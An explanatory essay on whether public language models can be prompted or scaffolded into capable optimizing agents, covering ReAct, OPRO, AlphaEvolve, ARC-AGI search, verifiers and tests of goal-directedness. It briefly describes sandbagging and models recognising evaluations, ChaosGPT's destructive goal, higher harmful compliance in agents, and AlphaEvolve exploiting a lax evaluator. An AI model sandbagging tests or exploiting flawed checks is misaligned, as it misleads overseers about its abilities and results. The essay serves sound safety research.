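# Whether a publicly deployed language model could be prompted or scaffolded into a capable optimizing agent, and how one would know

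## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Companies offer such models to the public as chat assistants, as services that other software can call, and as files that anyone can download. Programmers can write software that turns a released model's output into actions, such as running code or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model as new text. The combined system can work through a task of many steps with little human help. AI safety researchers have not settled how far outsiders can take this without retraining the model, or how anyone would find out. Developers test a model before release, but users keep inventing ways to run it as long as it is available.

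### Models, prompts and training

On a single call, a model only turns an input into an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on the software around models, writes this as y = LM(c), where c is the context, meaning everything the model receives on that call, and y is the output. The prompt is the part of the context that somebody writes to get a particular result. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step draws one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A prompt changes the text that the computation starts from but doesn't change the weights.

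Developers set a model's weights in stages (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. The result is a base model. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), who worked with GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that such training approximates how humans write. A base model may therefore continue a text in any way a person might have, including ways the user did not intend. For example, it may follow a request to translate a French sentence with more French.

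Post-training narrows that range. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on either human preferences or answers that a program can check, such as a mathematical result. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and Bengio and colleagues credit these "reasoning systems" with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. A user's one-line prompt may therefore bring out behaviour that the developer spent months training, so "without retraining" has to mean without retraining by the outsider.

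### What a scaffold adds

A model alone cannot open a file or visit a website, but ChatGPT can, because it is a larger system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, the model, from ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. The software that lets a model take actions like these is called a scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the parts of a simple scaffold: a system prompt, which is fixed text placed before every call; code that finds tool requests in the model's output and carries them out; code that extracts the final answer; and a grader that scores it. The grader is a verifier, which is a check outside the model on whether a proposed answer is right.

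Suppose a user wants a bug fixed in a program. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model outputs one of those commands, such as one to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the tests, appends the error messages to the text and calls the model again. The model may then output an edit to the code, and on the following call a command to rerun the tests. This continues until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches its limit on calls. The model's weights do not change between calls, and information carries over through text that the scaffold stores and sends back.

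Many writers now say "harness" instead of "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some of them use "scaffold" for what a programmer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the program that then runs it. The paper drops this distinction because the running program keeps rebuilding the assembled part. *SIA* treats the two words as equivalent, and in that broad sense "scaffold" covers all the software around the model.

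A test of an agent therefore tests a model together with its surroundings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, places agency in the coupling of the two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that the weights alone don't determine a benchmark score, because redesigning the commands and feedback can change what the same class of model accomplishes. The scaffold alone doesn't determine the score either. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. They trace much of the skill of current agents to training in planning and tool use by the companies that make the models.

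### Agents and optimizers

An agent is a scaffolded model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Reid and colleagues require this loop, so they do not count a program that passes text through a fixed series of model calls. When they say an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They do not claim that the agent has understanding or intent.

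An optimizer is a system that searches among options for those that score well on an objective, and still does so when circumstances change. A navigation app is an optimizer, while a sheet of printed directions is a fixed routine, however much searching went into writing it. Both may take a driver to a railway station by the same streets on an ordinary morning. If the police close a bridge on that route, the app compares the remaining routes and returns the fastest, but the sheet still lists the turn onto the bridge.

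*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a well-known, narrower definition, which reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally and has its objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper's example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does no searching, since its designer did all of it. It is harder to say what counts as "inside" for a model in a scaffold, because the objective may be an English sentence in the prompt, and the model may propose options that a verifier scores. The broader definition counts the whole arrangement as an optimizer if it searches, wherever the search takes place.

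An agent need not be an optimizer in either sense. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service agents that follow a handbook of standard procedures, with strict limits on what they may do. Such an agent chooses its next action based on what it observes, but it might do little more than match cases to handbook entries.

### Degrees of capability

Capability depends first of all on the objective. Reid and colleagues argue that software engineering is unusually favourable because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work, by contrast, has to be checked by a qualified practitioner. In long-range planning there may be nothing to check a plan against, and an early error compounds through every later step.

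The length of the tasks an agent can complete also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Reid and colleagues reproduce METR's chart for an 80% success rate, a stricter standard that can only shorten a given agent's horizon.

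A success rate can measure whether an agent succeeds at least once or succeeds consistently across repeated trials. If an agent completes a task on half its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then in ten attempts it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 99.9%, and on all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%. The first number matters to an attacker who can discard failures, while the second matters to a company that lets an agent pay its invoices. Any statement of what an agent can do therefore also needs to specify its run-time budget, meaning the tokens, attempts and time it may use on one task.

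### Existence, findability and discovery

The claim that a model "could" become a capable agent can mean any of three things. In what follows, R(M, s) is the success rate of model M in scaffold s, which includes the prompts, on a given set of tasks with a given run-time budget, and r is the rate that counts as capable.

- Existence: there is some s for which R(M, s) is at least r.
- Findability: a person with a stated amount of skill, time, money and access would probably find such an s.
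- Discovery: somebody has found one and measured the result.

If someone has found a prompt that works, or could find one, then such a prompt exists. Finding one also shows that a certain amount of effort was enough at least once. But a prompt that works may exist without anyone having found it or being able to, because it may lie beyond any practical search.

Each claim needs different evidence. Discovery requires a documented run that others can repeat. Findability requires data on how many people tried, what tools they used, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. A single working example would prove existence, but refuting it by trial is close to impossible, because each failed prompt rules out only itself. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of a hundred tokens, even without scaffold code. A refutation would have to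 come from an argument about the model itself.

The claim that a suitable prompt or scaffold exists must also be restricted, or it becomes trivial. A prompt that contains the answer, or a scaffold that includes a chess engine, would give a high R(M, s) for almost any model. The claim is interesting only if the model itself solves the task, and one check is whether the same scaffold still succeeds on tasks whose solutions its writer did not know.

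Reynolds and McDonell supply a small case in which a model's score under one prompt fell well short of what it could be prompted to do. OpenAI had reported that a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, translating French into English without worked examples in the prompt, scored 22.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Reynolds and McDonell repeated OpenAI's format through its public interface and got 18.7. They then used a prompt that contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. The score rose to 33.3, above the 27.9 they got from OpenAI's format with ten worked examples. The better prompt took little effort to find, but readers could not have told from the published result without examples that it existed. OpenAI's own score with 64 examples was higher still, at 38.3. Reynolds and McDonell could also only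 infer which size of model they were using, and translating a sentence is much simpler than pursuing an objective over many steps.

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do under better elicitation. In the translation case, the gap was at least 14.6 points, based on the repeated runs. Some gaps come from sandbagging, which is deliberate performance below a model's ability on a test, or from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

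This matters for the inability argument, a structured case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Taken literally, the argument is that no prompt or scaffold would make the system do it, which trials alone can hardly support. A more modest version is that the people who might plausibly try could not find one. That version is only as good as its estimate of who those people are and what methods are within their reach.

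### What outsiders can reach

Bengio and colleagues rank forms of release by how much control each gives outsiders. Four of these forms matter most for what an outsider could build.

| Form of access | What an outsider can change | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The wording of requests and the use of whatever tools the product includes | Weights, scaffold, monitoring, withdrawal of access |
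| Programming interface | Prompts, the number and order of calls, the whole scaffold | Weights, monitoring, withdrawal of access |
| Fine-tuning service | The same, plus further training on chosen examples | The weight files, the limits of the service, monitoring |
| Downloadable weights | Everything, including the removal of safeguards | Nothing in copies already made |

A user of a chat product can still run a loop by hand by copying results back into the conversation, but this is slow. A programming interface lets the user automate this loop, which removes most of the difference between a user and a builder of agents. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so an agent that needs it falls outside the strict question. Fine-tuning is still relevant because anyone who can download a model can also retrain it.

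Scaffolds may change what a model refuses as well as what it can accomplish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which models complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots. A developer that hosts its own model can respond by changing the safeguards for all users at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that no such remedy exists for downloadable weights: hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can obtain the file elsewhere. They estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones.

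The question is about models that are already public mainly because a downloaded model's weights do not change after release, while the prompts, tools and budgets around them improve. A test from release day measured the model only with the scaffolds available then.

### How the question arose

The question arose after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in 2020. Users soon noticed how much the model's answers depended on the wording of a request, and they shared what worked mostly on blogs and social media, as Reynolds and McDonell recount. Some used dialogue to lead the model through a mathematical problem step by step. At that stage, the uncertainty was about single skills, and whether a poor answer was due to the model or the prompt.

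In spring 2023 the doubt extended to whether models could be made into agents. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested early agents made from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR dates its public update on that work to 17 March. Soon afterwards the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that he was inspired by a description of the group's tests in the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4. The group thought someone would soon have built something similar anyway, and pointed to LangChain, a toolkit that other programmers had developed earlier and independently. This is fair evidence that the basic design was findable, but not that a version that works well was.

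In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz described a program that used GPT-4 to generate a list of tasks, rank them and carry them out with plug-ins for web browsing and other access. It tracked progress in an outside memory and added new tasks to the list. AutoGPT became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Mowshowitz's survey found that it had achieved almost nothing. It lost focus, got caught in loops and left work half-finished, and the favourable reports were mostly about things GPT-4 could do without it.

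Commentators disagreed about what this failure meant. Seth Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* took agency to mean the flexible pursuit of goals, and predicted that such wrappers would dramatically raise the effective intelligence of the model inside them. Herd was struck by how little work they took. A similar program, BabyAGI, had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. Somebody had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity, but it made no progress. Sarah Constantin argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that dangerous agents would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when the system changes how it represents the world, and that neither would arrive soon. Mowshowitz replied that wrappers could supply the robust goals after years of tinkering by people across the internet, and that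 causal models would come without special effort as AI systems' models of the world improved. He also thought it better to build agents from weak models right away than to face capable agents suddenly later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, were more hopeful, partly because such agents store their goals in plain language that people can read.

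Constantin and Mowshowitz disagreed about how hard the missing ingredients would be to obtain, and Mowshowitz expected only one of the two, robust goals, to come from the wrapper. Herd named other obstacles in a later comment on his own post. He said progress had been slower than he expected, partly because people seldom write out all the steps in their reasoning. Models therefore learned too little step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text, and developers had to add special training. He also blamed models' poor reading of web pages, which improved once they could process images. Both fixes were largely changes to the models, but scaffolds improved over the same years. By 2026 members of the public were running general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, and Reid and colleagues judged the technical barrier to deploying an agent to be low. The success of these later systems is weak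 evidence of how much more GPT-4, as it stood in 2023, could have done with a better scaffold.

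## How can prompts and chained calls make a language model optimize?

A single call to a language model returns one output, and nothing checks whether another output would have been better. An optimizer has to produce several options, score them, and use the scores to decide what to try next. Programmers have found several ways to make a model do this without changing its weights. The simplest adds the result of each action to the prompt, while the most elaborate store a collection of programs and call the model thousands of times to rewrite the better ones.

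### Reasoning, acting and observing

*SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, traces today's agents to a prompting pattern from 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the agent's context at step t as

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

the full record of observations o and actions a so far. The model gives each possible next action a probability that depends on c_t. The set of allowed actions, A, might hold three commands for looking things up. Yao and colleagues enlarged it to A ∪ L, where L is everything that one can write in language, so the model can output a "thought" in place of a command. A thought does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation. The scaffold only adds it to the context, where it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next command.

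"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a prompt that has the model alternate between thoughts and commands. The prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model was Google's PaLM-540B with its weights frozen. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia passage, the commands were search, lookup and finish. If the question is which of two magazines appeared first, the model outputs a thought that it needs both founding dates, then a search for the first magazine. The scaffold fetches the opening sentences of the article and adds them to the context. The model notes the year in its next thought and searches for the second magazine. Once both years are in the context, it outputs the finish command with the answer.

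The gains depended on the task. On HotpotQA, the method got 27.4% of answers exactly right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% that the same model got by reasoning without lookups. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, it scored 60.9% to the same model's 56.3%. The widest margin came in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where it beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs, they attributed 47% to reasoning errors. One frequent error was repeating the same thoughts and commands, which AutoGPT's users also encountered a year later. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the worked examples accounted for some of the gains, because their thoughts consistently steered towards success and they came from the same class of problem as the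 test.

By itself, this loop meets only half of the definition of an optimizer. The agent can respond to changing circumstances because each new observation enters the context before the next action. But it follows a single path, and nothing makes it compare that path with others. To compare them, it needs a record of earlier attempts and their scores.

### Memory outside the context window

Such a record soon becomes too long for the prompt, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, called its context window. The rest stays in a file or database until the scaffold copies some of it back. AlphaEvolve, a system for improving algorithms, works this way. According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a database stores the programs the models have written, along with their scores, and determines which ones go into future prompts. A program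 from early in a run can therefore reappear in a prompt much later.

Choosing what to copy back is also difficult. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote and revised Python programs that play Atari games. Before each revision, it saw either a single move and its reward or a longer stretch of play. The single move led to better results in four of the eight games, and the longer stretch did in the other four. A longer record can show the delayed consequences of a move, but frequent revision on short records seems to work better in some games. Somebody has to make this choice for each task, and readers can easily overlook it when a paper reports that "the model" improved.

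### Repeated attempts and the need for a verifier

The simplest way to get several options is to ask again. The earlier calculation, for ten attempts at even odds, extends to any number k of independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. At least one succeeds unless all k fail, which gives a probability of

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and over 99.9% in 8,000. A tester who looked at ten answers would have a 99% chance of seeing only failures. *HYSYNTH* (2024) gives a small real example, a puzzle in which grey shapes take the colour of a neighbouring dot. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced nearly correct programs in ten samples, and one correct program when the sample grew to 125.

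The formula gives the chance that a success is somewhere in the pile, and it's no use to anyone who cannot find it there. Picking one of the 8,000 outputs at random succeeds with probability 0.001, as if there had been a single call. Taking the most common answer does not help either if the right one turns up about eight times in 8,000 and some wrong one more often. A verifier can find it, but the verifier has to be strict. Suppose it passes every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right is then

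p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.001 and f = 1%, about 9% of the answers that pass are right. For 91% of them to be right, f has to fall to 0.01%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this difference in practice. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with tests to check each fix, one open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample each and 56% with 250. Where no automatic check existed, the accuracy of voting and learned scoring levelled off after several hundred samples. The formula also assumes a single value of p, but p varies between tasks. If p is 0.002 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average is again 0.001, but no number of attempts will solve more than half the tasks.

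### Greenblatt's experiment on ARC-AGI

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combined these pieces to attempt ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that language models were known to do badly on. Each task shows a few input grids with their correct outputs (the median is three pairs), and the test taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Each task follows a different rule because the designers wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for.

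*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the report on that year's competition, describes Greenblatt's scaffold for GPT-4o. The scaffold gave the model each task's example pairs and asked for a Python program that turns each input into its output, collecting thousands of programs per task. An interpreter ran the programs on the example pairs, and the scaffold ranked them by how well their outputs matched. It sent the most promising wrong programs back to GPT-4o for correction. The programs that did best on the examples then produced the answer for the test grid. The competition's public leaderboard allowed entrants up to $10,000 in model calls.

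| Method | Semi-private set (100 tasks) | Public evaluation set (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one direct answer | 5% | 9% |
| Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |

The 5% figure for GPT-4o, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) also gives, comes from the semi-private set, whose tasks the organisers had not published. It should be compared with 43%. On the public set, the gap is from 9% to 42%. A small part of that gap may arise because the rules allow two answers per test grid, while the direct figure rests on one. Even so, the same weights solved more than four times as many tasks on either set.

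The example pairs are an imperfect verifier here, because a program can fit three examples and still embody the wrong rule. The score also rose slowly with further attempts. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need around 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. If each program had a 0.001 chance of being correct on every task, a few thousand programs would have been enough for nearly all of the tasks, so the chance must be far smaller on many of them. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score now reflects both a method and its budget.

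### Showing the model its earlier scores

Repeating the same prompt wastes information because each attempt starts without the results of earlier ones. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and the model finds any given one in 1% of attempts. A single attempt finds all three one time in a million. A loop that keeps each improvement and then asks for the next needs about 300 attempts on average. This requires a score that rises before the solution is complete, because a verifier that reports only right or wrong can't show which partial improvements to keep.

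OPRO, short for "optimization by prompting", was an early and very plain version of such a loop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used it to find the best instruction to put before mathematical word problems from GSM8K, a set at school level. Each round had four steps:

1. The scaffold assembled a prompt with the 20 best instructions so far and their scores, in ascending order, three sample problems, and a request for a new instruction that would score higher.
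2. It called the proposing model eight times and collected eight new instructions.
3. A second model, the scorer, answered a fixed sample of training problems with each new instruction in place. The share of right answers became that instruction's score.
4. The scaffold added the new instructions and scores to the record and started again.

The prompt gave the model a list of instructions ordered from worse to better and asked for a better one, without explaining how to improve them. The scorer was PaLM 2-L, a Google model without post-training, and the proposer was its instruction-tuned version. With no instruction, PaLM 2-L got 34.0% of the GSM8K test problems right. With "Let's think step by step", a well-known instruction that people found by hand, it got 71.8%. With the loop's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it got 80.2%.

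These numbers show how much a base model's score could depend on a dozen words, but developers have since trained models to write out their steps unasked, so such an instruction now has less to add. The method also had limits that better wording would not remove. Yang and colleagues tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All three models they tried found the shortest route every time with 10 cities but never with 50. GPT-4's routes through 50 cities were on average 11% longer than the shortest route, slightly worse than those of a standard hand-designed method.

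### Evolutionary search over programs

Asking a model for a program rather than an answer removes some of this limit, because a program can do a lot of searching itself. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

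*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaEvolve works using the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. An ordinary search would add and remove edges, whereas AlphaEvolve changes programs that build graphs. It starts from a few simple programs, and in each generation it shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and gives it a numerical score, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. The language model replaces random mutation, and its changes are mostly sensible code.

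In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, the model writes optimizers and the scaffold selects among them. Each optimizer is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best object so far, rather than building an object directly. One slow, compute-intensive model call can then start a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute. Methods that search widely tend to do best early in a run, and ones that make fine adjustments tend to do best later.

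On 67 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Google DeepMind's launch announcement lists a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central one, more than anyone had found before. The system used Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro for these results. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the system works entirely at run time, without training on the target problem. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's review of its own product's first year, the company now regularly uses the system in designing its chips.

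By the time Google Cloud announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), programmers had already published open counterparts, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). More have followed, such as *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which persistent agents design and run experiments as part of the search.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem throughout. One method drew independent programs and kept the best, which equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without error, regardless of their scores. It equalled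 or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the ranking is rough. The price matters more than the ranking for judging what outsiders can do, because $20 per problem and a short program were enough to match some of the published results.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. Their search was inefficient. The most common kind of edit was tuning numerical settings, though changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits away from the starting code, and most of the budget went into unproductive branches.

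*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, from experiments in which a model decides what a learning program observes and what earns it a reward. On two grid-world tasks, independent samples had average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while the best designs from an evolutionary loop reached 97% and 76%. Comparing an average with a best result favors the loop, but the best of 30 independent samples also fell far short on every task. Gideoni and colleagues' problems may have been easier to solve with single samples, since a program that runs its own numerical search can get most of the way in one attempt. A design that has to get several choices right at once is closer to the case of the three improvements, where keeping partial progress saves most of the attempts.

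### Where does the optimizing take place?

One objection to all these systems is that the language model only guesses, while the optimizing is done by the verifier or by the person who designed the loop. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has made the best-known case that the verifier does it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced by itself could run without errors and reach the goal. Asking the model to check its own work did not help. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, self-criticism made the results worse because the model failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

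In a loop called LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, outside programs test it, and their criticisms go into the next prompt. The programs are guaranteed to judge correctly, so any plan they pass is sound. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) concludes that the model should be credited with potential answers and not with reasoning. That point does not depend on how good the answers are, which matters because the experiments are from 2023 and 2024 and the models have changed a good deal since. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) already described OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a stride forward, though it still failed on harder planning problems and did better with a verifier attached.

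The case for crediting the human designer rests on what people supply. For AlphaEvolve, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Small changes to these inputs can affect the result more than the search does. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of point set and got mediocre constructions. When they told it that a better size was possible, without saying how, the next run immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that size. Gideoni and colleagues worked on a problem where all their methods, and AlphaEvolve, had lowered a bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they restated the problem by hand, every method reached 0.3482. Nie and colleagues varied only whether the starting code was one function or several. In one data-science contest, the best run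 with several functions beat 86.6% of human entries, against 72.7% with one function. In another, one function did better, with 75.6% against 54.6%.

So the human contribution is real and often large, but that doesn't mean the human did the optimizing. The programmer of a navigation app also chooses the map, the measure of distance and the search method without knowing the route to the station. Greenblatt had not seen the semi-private tasks, so what he wrote could not have contained their answers, yet his scaffold did as well on them as on the public ones. He supplied a way of searching, and Chollet and colleagues note that the prompts for it take considerable work.

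In the repeated-attempts formula, the scaffold sets k and the verifier makes a success usable, but p comes from the model. If p were one in a trillion, 8,000 attempts would succeed with probability 0.000000008, so there would almost certainly be no correct answer to select. On ARC-AGI, however, search without a language model could do about as well as search with GPT-4o. Programs that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations had reached 40% in a single entry, though on a different hidden set of tasks. A person had to write those operations beforehand, whereas Greenblatt's scaffold got its candidates from GPT-4o in ordinary Python.

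Kambhampati's group's objection doesn't change what a released model can bring about as part of a combined system, because a plan that a model proposed and a checker approved has the same effects as one from a single program. But LLM-Modulo describes a competent system only where somebody can build a sound checker, and for many objectives, such as winning a long negotiation, nobody knows how to build one. The objection is therefore much more useful for identifying what an outsider still has to find, such as a sound checker, than for establishing which part of the system does the optimizing.

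### When models write their own scaffolds

That list gets shorter if a model can also write the loop. AlphaEvolve does this in part, since the model writes the search methods while the human writes the evaluator and some advice. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. In research systems, models now also write whole scaffolds, though Gideoni and colleagues found that the automated searches they tested did worse than a simple majority vote. Automated design is still rare in practice. Nie and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any, even for the wording of prompts, and they attribute this to the many choices an engineer must still get right.

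Part of the loop may also run inside the model. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, after training that included part of the public ARC tasks. ARC Prize guessed that o3 searches among possible chains of reasoning at run time, using another model to evaluate them, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked. If that guess is right, a user can start the kind of search that Greenblatt had to program by hand just by asking such a model a question.

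In either case, a person needs to supply only an objective and a way of scoring it, not the design of the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models could even help draft the checkers, with people correcting the drafts. What the system can be used for then depends on the share of wrong answers the checker accepts. Georgiev and colleagues found that evaluators they had written themselves accepted some wrong answers. Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at a finite set of points, and AlphaEvolve found functions that were positive at those points but not everywhere between them.

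## How would one tell an optimizer from a system that repeats learned patterns?

AlphaEvolve's code explicitly generates options, scores them and keeps the better ones. Most agents have no such code. When one of them reaches the right result, it may have compared several options, or it may have repeated the usual next step from similar training texts, which was right each time. On familiar tasks the output looks the same in both cases. The difference shows on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for predicting what a released model could do with an objective nobody has tried.

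### Search and steering

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer narrowly, as a system that internally searches through options using an explicit objective. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets this definition, because the definition concerns the system's structure, and one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. A brick, for example, perfectly maximises the objective of doing whatever it does. TreeQN, a learning agent, would qualify because its designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network itself.

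Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a criterion that can be applied without knowing a system's internals. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate partway through, the next steps correct the error and the program prints the same number. Rolling billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them mid-roll changes where they come to rest. Flint treats the property as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, while a robot with the goal of getting it there could also lift it over a barrier.

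A system could meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other, and the agent studied in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a possible example. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model, a text grid showing walls, the agent's position and a goal square. The model output one move at a time, either up, down, left or right. If somebody shifted the agent to a different square between two calls, the next prompt would show the new position and the model would compute a move from there. As long as it reaches the goal from most squares, it meets Flint's steering criterion. It may not meet the search criterion, because it could be comparing routes or it could have learned to move towards the goal symbol and step around walls, and in an open grid both produce the same moves.

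The disagreement can also go the other way. A program might search all the routes once, then follow the best one without checking its position. It does search against an explicit objective, but a single push off the route puts every later move in the wrong place.

The broad definition of an optimizer combines search with robustness to change. For somebody building an agent, steering towards a goal is closer to what matters, since a success rate depends only on results. Knowing whether a system searches helps predict when it will succeed. A rule like "move towards the goal" fails in a maze where the way out first leads backwards, while a search through routes still finds it. Even so, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* says that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Flint's criterion is hard to apply to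 a program that solves a problem by algebra in one step, because there is no intermediate state to disturb. *Defining optimization*, an outline of research on the concept, adds that even a formal definition may not be enough to classify a given system in practice, so researchers also need approximate methods.

### Changing the task

Behavioural tests can only approximately distinguish an optimizer from a system that repeats learned patterns. They don't directly show whether the system is searching, but each can rule out a simpler explanation of the system's success.

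A system that still reaches its goal when its route is blocked is not following a fixed script. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models build towers of blocks in a text world that replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into 20% of its replies. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the best result that their separately measured skills allowed. In another test, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. A system with a learned habit of retrying after errors could pass both tests, so passing them is little evidence of search.

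To rule out memorised layouts, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and also swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. However, the agent did worse on harder grids, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100% on grids without walls to 67% on the most maze-like ones. This decline is consistent with both a rough search of limited depth and a simple rule that works best on open grids.

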